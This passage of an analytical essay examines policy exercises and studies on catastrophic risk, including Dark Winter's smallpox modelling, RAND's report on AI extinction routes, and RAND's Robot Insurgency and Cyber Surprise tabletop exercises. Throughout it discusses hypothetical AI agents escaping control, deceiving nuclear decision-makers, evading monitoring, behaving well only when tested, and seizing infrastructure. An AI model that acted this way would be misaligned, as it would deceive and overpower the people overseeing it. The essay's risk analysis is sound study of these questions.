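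The directive also did not settle how to protect computers. Kaplan writes that it put the NSA in charge of securing every computer in the country, including private ones. The White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security*, an undated later draft, was more limited. It called for the government to encourage and assist private companies, and did not let the NSA examine another department's facilities without permission. Even so, Representative Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, objected to giving a foreign-intelligence agency a domestic role like this, and Congress passed a law overriding the directive. By Kaplan's account, the subject then disappeared from high-level politics for about a dozen years, and a series of intrusions during Bill Clinton's presidency shocked senior officials who had forgotten NSDD-145 or never heard of it.

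### The smallpox exercise

Dark Winter was a tabletop exercise held at Andrews Air Force Base, outside Washington, on 22 and 23 June 2001. Its organisers included a biodefence centre at Johns Hopkins University, the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the ANSER Institute for Homeland Security. O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby (2002) wrote in *Shining Light on "Dark Winter"* that its purpose was to examine the challenges a bioterrorist attack would pose for senior policymakers. Lakoff writes in *Unprepared* that advocates of biodefence also developed the exercise to help convince officials that a bioweapons attack was a serious threat, even though nobody could readily assess how likely one was.

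In Dark Winter, former senior officials played members of the National Security Council, with journalists among the observers. Sam Nunn, a former senator, played the president, and Frank Keating, the governor of Oklahoma, played himself. The players held three meetings, set over two weeks in a fictional December 2002.

At the first meeting, the players learned of 24 confirmed smallpox cases in Oklahoma City, according to The Vindicator's *Dark Winter*, a 2001 newspaper summary. They did not know how the disease had spread but assumed that terrorists had released it. The president ordered faster vaccine production, and health workers began vaccinating people who had been in contact with the first victims. About a week later in the scenario, there were some 2,000 cases. CIDRAP's *In simulated smallpox attack, vaccine shortage crippled national response* recounts that by day 13 there were 16,000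 cases and 1,000 deaths, and vaccine was running out. The attackers had released the virus in three shopping malls. State and federal leaders quarrelled over vaccine and restrictions on movement, and Keating warned that the governors would not let Washington turn their states into "leper colonies".

The players also received a worst-case projection of 3 million cases and 1 million deaths by early February. They never played through those weeks, but Duffy, retelling the exercise in the magazine Backwoods Home, wrote that a million Americans "were dead" within seven weeks, as if this had been the outcome.

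### Ten infections or two

The projection depended heavily on the assumption that each infected person would infect ten others. At that rate, one case leads to 1,000 new cases in the third round of infection. It leads to 27 if each person infects three others, and to 8 if each infects two.

Later that year, researchers led by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used a much lower transmission rate in *Modeling Potential Responses to Smallpox as a Bioterrorist Weapon* (Meltzer, Damon and colleagues, 2001). They assumed that 100 people were infected at first and that each infectious person would infect three others. Even at that rate, quarantine alone would stop the outbreak only if the authorities isolated at least half of the people with obvious symptoms every day. The team had also reviewed records of past outbreaks, and a Fox News opinion article quoted their conclusion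 that nobody could reliably show an average rate above two. The article, which suggested that Dark Winter might be "critically flawed", also described the last naturally occurring case, in October 1977. Of that patient's 161 contacts, 12 were unvaccinated and had met him face to face, and none of the 12 became ill.

The critics' number also has problems. Many people in past outbreaks were immune, whereas the United States had stopped routine vaccination decades before the exercise. An average over a whole outbreak also includes the period after doctors have recognised the disease and begun isolating patients, while the worst spread after a secret attack might come earlier. Dark Winter's designers relied largely on Yugoslavia's 1972 outbreak, in which each early case led to roughly 11 to 13 more by one estimate. That makes ten new infections per case defensible for the first round of infection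 but much harder to defend for later rounds, since Yugoslavia stopped its outbreak at 175 cases with quarantine and mass vaccination. *Dark Winter and the spring of 1972* (2006) adds that the exercise ignored the social conditions in which that epidemic had developed, including that it mainly affected marginalised people.

The organisers later assumed a transmission rate closer to the critics' figure, but some of them continued to warn about a smallpox attack. For a later smallpox exercise involving transatlantic leaders, the Center for Health Security assumed that each case would infect three people in the first round and only 0.25 in the second. Its *Dark Winter* page describes that exercise's modelling inputs as fictional and the exercise as a teaching resource. But Tara O'Toole and Thomas Inglesby, who helped write Dark Winter, also contributed to *Rethinking Smallpox* (Weiss, Weiss and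 colleagues, 2004). *Rethinking Smallpox* argued that policymakers had not adequately considered a competent attack and had to plan for an aerosolised or engineered virus. If they were right, natural outbreaks may be a poor guide to a deliberate one.

The table applies each assumption to 100 people infected in an initial attack. It uses simple multiplication, so it is an illustration and not a forecast from any of the models.

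| Assumption | New infections per case, first round | Second round | Total infected after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Winter | 10 | 10 | 11,100 |
| Meltzer and colleagues, before any controls | 3 | 3 | 1,300 |
| An average of two | 2 | 2 | 700 |
| The later transatlantic exercise | 3 | 0.25 | 475 |

### From the exercise to the vaccination plan

Vice President Dick Cheney watched the videotapes of Dark Winter and asked for a briefing soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to Pitt Med, the University of Pittsburgh's medical magazine. The government later outlined a voluntary plan to vaccinate up to 10.5 million people against smallpox in phases. Scientific American reported that the plan rested partly on mock scenarios and mathematical models, and named Dark Winter as the gravest of the scenarios. The magazine also reported that some scientists saw little data to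 support such widespread vaccination.

But Pitt Med recalls that few people heard about the exercise at first, and that most who did were not very worried until September's attacks and the anthrax letters that followed. Those events might have led to a vaccination plan anyway. Planners could also consult the CDC's model, which used a transmission rate of three. None of these accounts shows that the plan's calculations used Dark Winter's rate of ten, so the evidence that the exercise drew officials' attention to smallpox is much stronger than the evidence that its transmission rate determined what they did. The programme fell far short of its target, with only about 40,000 civilians vaccinated.

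Some of the exercise's lessons hardly depended on the disputed transmission rate. Governors and federal officials could quarrel over who controlled the vaccine whether each patient infected two people or ten. It is less clear how much the vaccine shortage depended on the rate. There would be too few doses for everyone either way, but if the disease spread slowly, health workers might need to vaccinate only patients' contacts. The projected million deaths depended almost entirely on the rate. The players could have seen this if the organisers had shown them the projection at rates of two, three and ten.

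### How far the comparison with AI holds

Dark Winter was more realistic than *WarGames* but in one respect more misleading. Nobody was likely to treat the film as a source of data, so officials had to find out for themselves whether an outsider could break into military computers, and their conclusion then no longer depended on the film. Dark Winter came from specialists and gave its players numbers. A former official who heard a projection of 3 million cases could not easily tell that changing one input would have reduced it to a small fraction of that. Policymakers can therefore discover a real weakness through fiction, which experts then confirm, and be given a contestable number by a carefully researched exercise.

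*WarGames* and Dark Winter both gained attention, but they are also a poor guide to how often alarming stories turn out to be right, because people remember the ones that led to action. Three months before he saw *WarGames*, Reagan had called for lasers that could shoot down Soviet missiles. Bankston told MEL Magazine that science-fiction writers had directly inspired the idea, and that the administration spent heavily on it although the technology was far out of reach. Weinberg denies that films shaped Reagan's nuclear policy. If Bankston is right about the writers, Reagan's White House took up both an idea from *WarGames* that experts could confirm and a missile defense idea from science fiction that they could not make work.

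Hacking and smallpox were both known hazards. The NSA was already breaking into other countries' systems, and *Notes on the Evolution of Computer Security Policy in the US Government* (Warner, 2015) traces official concern about the security of government computers back to 1965. Smallpox had killed people within living memory, and experts had enough outbreak records to argue about whether each patient would infect two, three or ten others.

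A general loss of control, strictly defined as one that people cannot reverse, has no precedent. The *WarGames* comparison, which commentators revived after the AI agent incidents of 2026, is therefore most useful for judging particular steps in a scenario. An official can ask whether a program with a given set of credentials could switch off its own monitoring, and a security team might have the answer within a week, as Latham did. That answer would be little evidence of whether a system would try to do so, or whether people could regain control afterwards.

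The lesson of Dark Winter may matter more for AI, because designers of AI exercises also need numbers, such as how quickly a system can copy itself or how often a shutdown fails. They can measure some of these in a laboratory, but they have no historical records like those for smallpox to check whether the results would hold outside it.

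## RAND's attempt to find out whether AI could cause human extinction

Analysts can test a scenario that has no precedent by working out what might stop it. Three RAND researchers did this for human extinction, the most extreme AI scenario, in their May 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. The lead author, physical scientist Michael Vermeer, wrote in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that he, an engineer and a mathematician tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity". The hypothesis rested on the reasoning that people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread for an AI system to kill them all with any tool it might have.

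One convincing scenario would disprove the hypothesis, but a failed search would show only that three people had not found one. The word "conclusively" also made the hypothesis hard to disprove, because a scenario that only might work would not be enough.

The team counted only the death of every human being as extinction. They asked whether an AI system could cause extinction, not whether it would try, so their findings are about plausibility and don't include a probability. Vermeer wrote that forecasters often put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at between 0 and 10 per cent, and that his team doubted such figures were much use to policymakers.

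RAND's study was a written analysis, although The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the report at length, calls it a wargame. Analyses of this kind are fairly rare in the field. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) found that discussions of sudden loss of control tend to pay less attention to concrete scenarios and risk models.

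### Nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate-altering chemicals

The RAND team considered three ways AI might lead to nuclear war. A government could include AI in its decisions about nuclear weapons, an AI system could deceive the people who make those decisions, or it could gain unauthorised control of the weapons if safeguards were weak. The team "could find no plausible way" for any of these to cause extinction, mainly for physical reasons. Even if all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads exploded, they could not hit everyone directly or irradiate all usable farmland. They would also produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs.

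This conclusion applies to today's weapons. Edward Geist, also of RAND, agreed in The Debrief that existing weapons probably could not cause extinction, but added that a country could apparently build an arsenal that might.

The team was less sure about pathogens. Vermeer pointed out that a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. An attack would have to kill more than 99.99995 per cent of 8 billion people to leave fewer than 4,000 survivors. The team thought lethality was less of an obstacle than reaching everyone, because some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood the danger. An AI system would need human helpers or capable robots to reach them. But the people who kept its electricity and computers running would be dying too, and the infrastructure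 it depended on "would almost certainly shut down".

The RAND team could not determine whether pandemics were a likely extinction risk and could not rule them out. In Scientific American, Vermeer called pandemics "a plausible extinction threat", which sounds more definite than the report's wording.

The team judged that ordinary climate change would not cause human extinction, because people could move, if necessary to the poles. But industry can make gases that warm the planet far more than carbon dioxide does and stay in the atmosphere for centuries. The team concluded that enough of these gases could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The main obstacles were organising production on a huge scale and hiding it and its effects from international monitoring.

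According to The Sociable, the team called this scenario "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but said it was unclear how AI would help bring it about. The scenario that came closest to disproving the hypothesis therefore might not require AI, and it is better evidence that extinction is possible than that AI adds much to the danger.

Considering the routes separately may understate the danger. The report acknowledges that a capable adversary might combine them, so no single route would have to kill everyone. The survivors of a collapse would also be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. But using several routes would give the adversary more systems to control and more activity to hide.

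The team concluded that none of the three routes could plausibly end in extinction unless someone or something intended it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* instead assumes that an AI system needs only the competence to make and carry out plans that end in catastrophe, whether or not it intends that result. The two positions are closer than they look if a system might adopt extinction as a step towards some other goal, because extinction would then count as an objective in RAND's sense, even if no human had chosen it. Vermeer accepted that someone might create a system with everything it needed to cause extinction, "perhaps even unintentionally".

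### Four requirements that analysts can watch

The team concluded that an AI system's attempt to cause extinction would fail unless the system had all of the following:

- an objective of causing human extinction
- control over the key physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it

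Analysts can't measure the risk that AI will kill everyone, but they can ask an electricity company how long its power stations would run without staff. If the answer rises from days to months over several years, one obstacle to extinction is getting weaker. If it doesn't change, that obstacle remains, even if AI systems get much better at conversation. The table gives examples of what analysts might watch for each requirement, but it isn't RAND's list.

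| Requirement | Something to watch | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Tests in which a system pursues harmful aims that nobody gave it | The system may recognise the test and behave well |
| Control of physical systems | How many industrial plants and robots accept commands from AI | Owners may not know everything that is connected |
| Persuasion and concealment | How often a system deceives people or evades monitoring in trials | Real operators may be more or less careful than those in the trial |
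| Operating without people | How much maintenance at power stations and data centres machines do unaided | Machines that handle routine work may fail in a breakdown |

If extinction by AI requires all four conditions, it also can't be more likely than the least likely of them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chances of AI systems meeting the four conditions by a certain date are 20, 60, 80 and 1 per cent. The chance that one system meets them all is then at most 1 per cent. This limit holds however the conditions are related, but only if the list is correct.

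By RAND's reasoning, an AI system would need all four capabilities on the list to cause human extinction, so gaining one does not bring extinction a quarter of the way closer. Vermeer noted that developers have already seen AI systems with some capacity for deception, but even a very deceptive system could not cause extinction if it still needed human electricians. The requirement furthest from being met therefore deserves the closest attention, and an analyst should decide in advance what change in it would lead to action.

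### Robots and the need for human help

Two of the requirements, controlling physical systems and surviving without people, depend heavily on what machines can physically do. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) considered what might happen if capable robots became common. They compared robots to the limbs of a body whose brain could be AI. They worried most that millions of robots might be "a software update away" from serving an adversary, who would not have to build them because homes and businesses would already have bought them.

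Most of the threats they describe involve misuse, from a criminal using a hijacked robot to stalk someone to a hostile state attacking infrastructure. But they also name misaligned AGI as a possible source of the worst attacks. One example is a coordinated attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, which handle a third of the country's container shipping. About a million people live or work in the area. Repairs could be slow because people would no longer trust robots, and if robots had taken over much of the repair work, there might be too few trained humans to do it.

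The same change would weaken an obstacle described in the extinction report. An AI system that caused a pandemic today would soon lose its electricity because it depends on people to maintain the power stations. It might keep its electricity if robots did that work. As robots take over such work, people also come to depend more on machines.

It is hard to tell how close this is. Vermeer and colleagues thought somebody could plausibly build a generally capable robot controlled by AGI in the near future, but acknowledged that many technical problems remained and that experts disagreed about when AGI would arrive. They also compared the number of robots with the much smaller federal workforce. That comparison shows how hard supervision might be, but it is weak evidence of whether AI could manage without people, because the total includes drones and autonomous vehicles, and a delivery drone can't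 repair a transformer. A more useful indicator would count only robots that combine the features Vermeer and colleagues considered most dangerous: mobility, skilled handling of objects and enough onboard computing power to run an AGI model.

The paper recommends three layers of protection: safe design, then security against tampering and hacking, then laws and incentives. A robot should have only the features its job requires, because a hacked robot vacuum cleaner can do much less harm than a hacked humanoid. Other possible rules include keeping AGI out of robots' control systems and allowing software updates only through a cable at an authorised charging station. Some restrictions would depend on location, so a cleaning robot might be acceptable in an ordinary office but not in the Oval Office.

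The features that make a robot dangerous also make it useful, so Vermeer and colleagues found few such rules, if any, that could apply everywhere without economic harm. They also expected bans to be hard to enforce. They still wanted governments to start soon, because designs and standards are easier to change before robots become widespread. RAND later developed an exercise about a similar attack, in which the AI also controls water and power supplies.

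### Whether extinction is the right threshold

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that raises awareness of extinction risks, argued in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that the RAND team had set too high a threshold, because an adversary that wants control rarely needs to kill everyone. The Netherlands, which had a population of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about one in 8,000 of the country's inhabitants. The Observatory argued that once an AI system had control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

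The example shows that surrender can require far fewer deaths than extinction. But the Dutch faced an army already in their country, and the figure excludes people killed in the fighting before the surrender. Allied armies ended the occupation five years later, so the Dutch regained control, though with enormous losses. An AI system would need some equivalent of the occupying army, so RAND's second and third requirements would still apply.

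The fourth requirement, that the system can survive without people, is more vulnerable to this criticism. A system that ruled people could make them maintain its power stations until robots were ready to replace them. An analyst who waited for signs that AI could survive without people could therefore miss an earlier loss of control.

The extinction threshold also obscures dangers that matter to officials but fall well short of extinction. The Observatory pointed out that the report treats two of its three routes to nuclear use, deception and unauthorised control, as serious risks. A defence minister would want to prevent a nuclear war even if some people were certain to survive it. A commenter on the Observatory's article replied that RAND had deliberately limited the study's scope and was not trying to reassure anyone about nuclear war. That is a fair defence of the study, but it does not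 justify citing the study as a reason to ignore AI in nuclear command.

Some RAND researchers have used other thresholds. Benjamin Boudreaux told The Debrief that AI could be an existential risk without killing anyone, if people stopped engaging in meaningful activity. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026), Alvin Moon, who had also worked on the extinction report, and Boudreaux recommended tracking how many humans belong to the groups whose agreement settles a decision, and checking whether an organisation could return decisions to people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly separates literal extinction from wider catastrophe and argues that the probability of extinction is not the only measure that matters.

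One advantage of using extinction as a threshold is that nobody disputes what it means. Many of the warnings are also about extinction. Hundreds of AI researchers signed a statement that called for reducing "the risk of extinction from AI", so it was reasonable for RAND to test whether AI could cause it. But showing that extinction would be difficult is much less informative about loss of control.

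### Whether analysts can foresee a more capable adversary's methods

The Observatory's other main criticism was that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI system would limit itself to three methods, and that its authors were trying to predict the plans of something "vastly smarter than they are". A commenter answered that even a superhuman system would have a limited set of tools, and that the critics should give a concrete example of a tool RAND had missed.

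This criticism matters more for some routes than for others. The nuclear finding depends mainly on the number of warheads, the area of farmland and where people live, which greater intelligence alone doesn't change. An adversary could get around it only by building more weapons or adding another method. The pathogen finding depends partly on whether isolated communities stay isolated, which a persuasive system might influence. The obstacle to the chemical route depends even more on human behavior, because inspectors would have to notice what was happening, and a sufficiently deceptive system could prevent that. RAND's conclusions are therefore more reliable when they rest on physical quantities than when they rest on people detecting deception.

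Physical limits could also slow an AI system's progress before it became that capable. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, describes the argument that AGI needs specialised computing infrastructure that takes years to build, which would give society time to notice early signs and respond. But the extra time helps only if people recognise the signs and can act on them.

If an AI could always use methods that analysts cannot foresee, no analysis could ever reassure an official, and emergency planners would have little to prepare for. The response would have to shift to the system's development. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* takes this approach. It places most safeguards early and suggests that developers stop when, for example, models approach dangerous levels of automated AI research.

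Vermeer opposed shutting down AI development. He argued that people care a great deal about its benefits and should not give them up to avoid a "potential but highly uncertain catastrophe". That may be right, but it doesn't follow from his team's findings, because the team never estimated how likely an AI system was to try to cause human extinction. People who want much stronger measures often do so because they think the probability of catastrophe is high. Barnett and Scher, for example, argue in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) that catastrophe is highly likely on the current path.

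### Planning without an agreed probability

Governments may not have to settle that disagreement before they prepare. *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) argues that national-security leaders often have to respond to events they did not choose, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Policymakers could see many of the forces behind these events but mostly failed to plan for the most difficult forms they might take. Since nobody knows exactly how AI will develop, leaders should be ready to adapt their plans whether they expect rapid progress or not.

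Chorev and Predd's proposal is more modest than the title suggests. They want governments to prepare for difficult outcomes, identify practical steps and debate strategies with humility, which doesn't require anyone to believe that the worst will happen. Girven likewise describes RAND's AGI exercises as a way to prepare rather than predict.

Chorev and Predd chose only crises that did happen, so their examples, like *WarGames* and Dark Winter, can't show how often an alarm proves false. The case for preparing is stronger when someone works out how likely the event would have to be. If L is the loss, r is the fraction of it that preparation would prevent, and C is the cost of preparing, then preparation is worthwhile on average when the probability p satisfies:

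p > C / (r × L)

Suppose a $10 million programme would prevent 1 per cent of a loss of $30 billion, roughly the cost of the cheapest scenario that Stix and colleagues examined. The programme would save $300 million if the event happened, so it is worthwhile if the chance of the event is above about 3.3 per cent. An official who puts the chance at 5 per cent and one who puts it at 50 per cent can both support the programme.

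Extinction makes this method too permissive. Valuing 8 billion lives at $10 million each gives a loss of $80 quadrillion. If the same programme still prevented 1 per cent of the loss, it would be worthwhile even if the probability of extinction were one in 80 million. Almost any extinction scenario could pass that test, including many that don't merit funding. In September 2026, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reported that AI researchers had publicly acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity within a decade. A government can't decide how much to spend on that basis without an estimate of how far above zero the chance is.

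The objection matters in practice because ministries have limited staff and money. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* argued in July 2025 that more urgent harms from AI should come first when resources are limited. It also claimed that language models had stopped improving rapidly, which is hard to reconcile with the doubling times that the UN panel reported a year later, but the argument about resources doesn't depend on that claim. A contributor to Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* thought that humanity's disempowerment and extinction could be more likely than not. Someone with that view has good reason to put other harms second, but an official who thinks the chance is one in a million doesn't.

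RAND's method offers funders a partial way to choose between scenarios. Before funding a scenario, they could ask its advocates to name the mechanism, the obstacles and the indicators that would show the obstacles weakening. A scenario that depends on an unspecified invention would fail this test. Funders could also cut support if the indicators stopped moving, which is harder to arrange when the only argument for funding is that the outcome would be terrible. But this approach favours scenarios that analysts already know how to describe, and the Observatory argued that the most dangerous methods might not be among them.

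Advocates also have to show that a measure would work, because in the formula even a huge loss doesn't justify a programme that would prevent none of it. Vermeer recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on powerful greenhouse gases, better pandemic surveillance and research on AI safety. These measures do well on this test because they don't rely on AI being the cause. Better control of AI agents would also have immediate benefits. A July 2026 paper from RAND lists agents that wiped company codebases among existing failures, and cites a Deloitte survey in which only one in five companies adopting AI had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

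Policymakers find it harder to do without probabilities when a measure is expensive or competes directly with another. RAND (2024) assessed AI alongside asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, severe climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes to inform FEMA, the US emergency-management agency. Planners can store food and test emergency communications without ranking those six hazards, because both measures would help with several of them. A ban on general-purpose robots would help with only some AI scenarios and could do considerable economic harm, so a government considering one needs at least a rough idea of how likely those scenarios are.

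## RAND's exercises on a rogue AI attack, 2025 to 2026

Governments can rehearse their response to a scenario even if they disagree about how likely it is. In spring 2025, RAND began running an exercise called Robot Insurgency, in which players advise the president of the United States after a cyberattack kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the story, they learn that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the exercise with 50 participants. Michael Vermeer, who led RAND's extinction study, co-wrote it.

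RAND's case for such exercises rests on the plausibility and high stakes of AGI arriving soon, rather than on a forecast. In an interview published as RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025), Jim Mitre, who directs the division behind the exercises, said he did not know how AI would develop over the next five years. He thought it plausible that AGI was close, and because the consequences would be so great, he considered it "prudent to think through what that would mean".

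A Canadian exercise held the same spring led to a stronger claim. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, ran the day-long exercise with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* urged governments to act immediately on the most challenging scenarios, partly because of their "increasing plausibility". That comes close to saying that the scenarios are becoming more likely, a claim that requires evidence Mitre's argument does not need.

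### How the exercise works

Robot Insurgency follows RAND's older "Day After" method, in which players face a crisis and reason through its implications and their options. Each session lasts two hours, involves 10 to 16 people and requires no preparation. The players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in emergencies, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. Players represent the interests of their assigned office but need not imitate anyone who has held it. RAND often calls these sessions games, but Robot Insurgency is a tabletop exercise, not a wargame, because the designers wrote the second turn before the players made their decisions in the first.

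In turn 1, an expert briefs the committee on a huge cyberattack against autonomous vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that run water and power supplies. Besides the deaths in Los Angeles, there are disruptions across the country, and a fictional intelligence assessment reports similar attacks worldwide. Nobody knows who is responsible. The players discuss possible culprits, military options against any state that seems to be involved, and whether to shut down digital systems.

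Turn 2 is set a week later, when the players receive confirmation that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and begun taking over factories, and they do not communicate. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible, so the scenario probably meets even the strict definition of loss of control.

The designers gave the agents no known motive. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, including a motive made an act seem more probable. Without one in the exercises, the players had to guess at the agents' goals to choose a response, and they wanted to better understand a rogue agent's psychology and how to communicate with one.

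The exercise is set in late 2025 or early 2026, within about a year of the runs. RAND told players to assume that technology, politics and known weaknesses were much the same as at the time of play, except where the scenario specified a change. This made the crisis feel close and spared players an argument about the distant future. But sceptics could object that the scenario had AI agents seizing factories worldwide only a year or so after January 2025, when Bengio reported that experts agreed existing AI systems could not undermine human control.

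### Who took part

Smith and colleagues list the participants in each run by background. The totals below come from adding up their figures.

| Participants | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former US government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former US government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
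| Junior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former officials, and 11 of them played in the fourth run. Some officials were very senior, including former deputy secretaries. The first three runs consisted mostly of analysts, and nine of the 12 players in the third were junior analysts.

Smith and colleagues note how many runs produced each of many findings. Anything that came up in all four runs must have come up among the 11 officials in the last one. This applies to the argument over who was responsible, the fear of further attacks, the wish to shut down particular systems, and the view that the United States would need international help, including China's, against a rogue AI agent. The public's reaction came up in only two runs, and the worry that the agents had compromised ordinary communications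 came up in only one, so those concerns may have come entirely from analysts.

RAND invited officials whose offices worked on AI policy, whose agencies AGI might affect, or who had shown an interest in the subject. It also invited people recommended by earlier invitees or by its own AI experts. This is a sensible way to find people who might handle a real crisis, but it probably misses officials who consider the subject fanciful, whose reactions matter most for judging whether the scenario is convincing.

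RAND started the project itself and paid for it with operating income and gifts. The donors were DALHAP Investments, Ergo Impact, Founders Pledge, Charlottes och Fredriks Stiftelse, Good Ventures, Longview, Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Several are known for funding work on catastrophic risks from AI. RAND states that its donors have no influence over findings or recommendations, and nothing in the results suggests otherwise. Funding can still affect which crises RAND chooses for its exercises. Smith and colleagues write that they "chose to lean into the risk of the loss of control" because people often describe its potential size as very large.

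### Why the response depended on the culprit

If China had launched the attack, the players considered it an act of war and favoured an assertive response that would stop China from taking advantage elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had launched it, the players wanted a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it. If a rogue AI agent had launched it, they thought the United States would have to work with China at once to lock down networks and stop the agent from spreading.

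The players saw these responses as incompatible, since a government can hardly rush forces towards the Taiwan Strait while asking Beijing for close cooperation. They may have slightly overstated the conflict, because a government could raise its forces' readiness and still ask China to isolate a particular data centre.

What a player recommends in turn 1 looks like a test of what that player believes. Someone who wants to call Beijing for help seems to take the rogue AI explanation seriously, and someone who wants to mobilise seems not to. But the choice also depends on which mistake the player fears more. To simplify, let p be the probability that a rogue AI agent is responsible and 1 − p the probability that China is. Let W be the harm from confronting China when it is innocent, and T the harm from trusting China when it is guilty. Cooperation then has the lower expected harm when:

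p > T / (T + W)

If an unnecessary war and misplaced trust would be equally bad mistakes, the committee should cooperate only if it thinks a rogue AI agent is the more likely culprit. If the war would be nine times as bad, the committee should cooperate whenever it puts the probability of a rogue AI above 10 per cent. So a player who wants to call Beijing may think the AI explanation quite unlikely, while a colleague who wants to mobilise may think it fairly likely but fear for Taiwan. An observer can't work out their beliefs from their recommendations without knowing how they weigh the two mistakes.

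"China" and "a rogue AI agent" can also both be correct explanations of an attack. An agent built in China could escape its operators' control, or a state could release one deliberately and then be unable to stop it. Players asked for ways to identify an agent's origin or owner and, separately, to tell an accident from an intentional attack. Investigators might trace the software within days but never be sure whether the people who built or ran it intended the damage.

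Another RAND exercise, Cyber Surprise, leaves open who or what is behind the attacks. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter article on RAND's report, describes six sessions held in 2025. In the scenario, China has built an AI system called LING MAO that finds and repairs weaknesses in software, and American intelligence starts losing its long-standing access to Chinese networks. Cyberattacks then hit American manufacturing, banking and telecommunications, and Taiwan, where a typhoon is approaching. The evidence points towards Beijing, but it would also fit an AI system beyond its operators' control or a third party exploiting the confusion.

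Many players in Cyber Surprise argued for aggressive measures, such as sabotaging LING MAO or using the remaining access to Chinese networks before it vanished. Some suggested stealing the model. LING MAO was closing off American access regardless of who had launched the attacks, so even a player who suspected an escaped AI system had a reason to act against LING MAO. The players' proposals therefore don't necessarily show that they blamed China. Designers could test whether the loss of access drove these proposals by running the same cyberattacks without it and seeing whether players still wanted to escalate.

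### Measures worth taking whoever was responsible

Since players in Robot Insurgency were not certain who had attacked, they also looked for "no-regret" responses, meaning steps they would take whoever was responsible. These included strengthening cyberdefences around critical infrastructure and military assets, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and making plans to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and autonomous vehicles.

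These steps could still cause considerable regret. Disconnecting a data centre might cut off a hospital that depends on it, and the players asked for estimates of how their emergency measures would affect the economy and society. They also doubted that the government could carry out a large shutdown. They wanted to know which infrastructure to disconnect first, but nobody had a detailed list, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. Some thought that shutdown switches would have to be physically built into devices, since an attacker who controlled the software could disable any other kind. In two of the runs, players raised concerns about security and civil rights if such switches became common.

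Players also wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care, and arrangements with the companies, many of them foreign, that make connected devices. These measures would help in almost any large cyberattack, so several threats can count towards the case for them. In the earlier example, a $10 million programme that would prevent 1 per cent of a $30 billion loss is worthwhile if the chance of the event is above about 3.3 per cent. An official who put the chance of a rogue AI attack at 1 per cent would reject the programme if that were its only use. The same official should support it if there were also a separate 4 per cent chance of an equally damaging attack by a state or criminals, and the programme worked as well against them.

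Officials can therefore want most of what the players asked for without believing in rogue AI. Better evidence of that belief would be their support for measures that make little sense without a rogue AI threat. Players wanted some measures of this kind, such as rules of engagement for an opponent that exists mainly in cyberspace and a means of counterattacking it. Their ideas for a counterattack ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. In all four runs, they also thought it would help to set up a back channel with China on rogue AI before any crisis.

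But the players mostly asked for these things in turn 2, when the rogue agents were already an established part of the scenario. If an official spent money on one of these requests after returning to work, that would be much clearer evidence that the official had found the scenario credible.

### What the exercise can and cannot show about belief

In the second turn of Robot Insurgency, the briefing told players what had happened, and they had to respond without debating whether it was true. In a real crisis, the committee would receive an intelligence assessment with a stated level of confidence, and some members might reject it. One member might suspect that Beijing had invented the rogue agents to hide its own attack. That argument could well take up most of a real meeting.

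Turn 1 comes closer to a test because it doesn't say who is responsible. But the exercise is part of a series called "Day After AGI", so players have good reason to suspect AI from the start. If a player raised the possibility of a rogue agent in turn 1, it might have been only because of the series' name.

Smith and colleagues publish no measure of players' beliefs from before or after the exercise. Notetakers recorded the discussions. RAND analysts who had watched then identified the issues that decisions seemed to depend on, and the capabilities and plans that players had asked for or implied. At the end of turn 2, the facilitator had the players look back on their initial responses and strategies. This can show that they regretted a decision, but not whether they now thought a rogue AI attack more likely.

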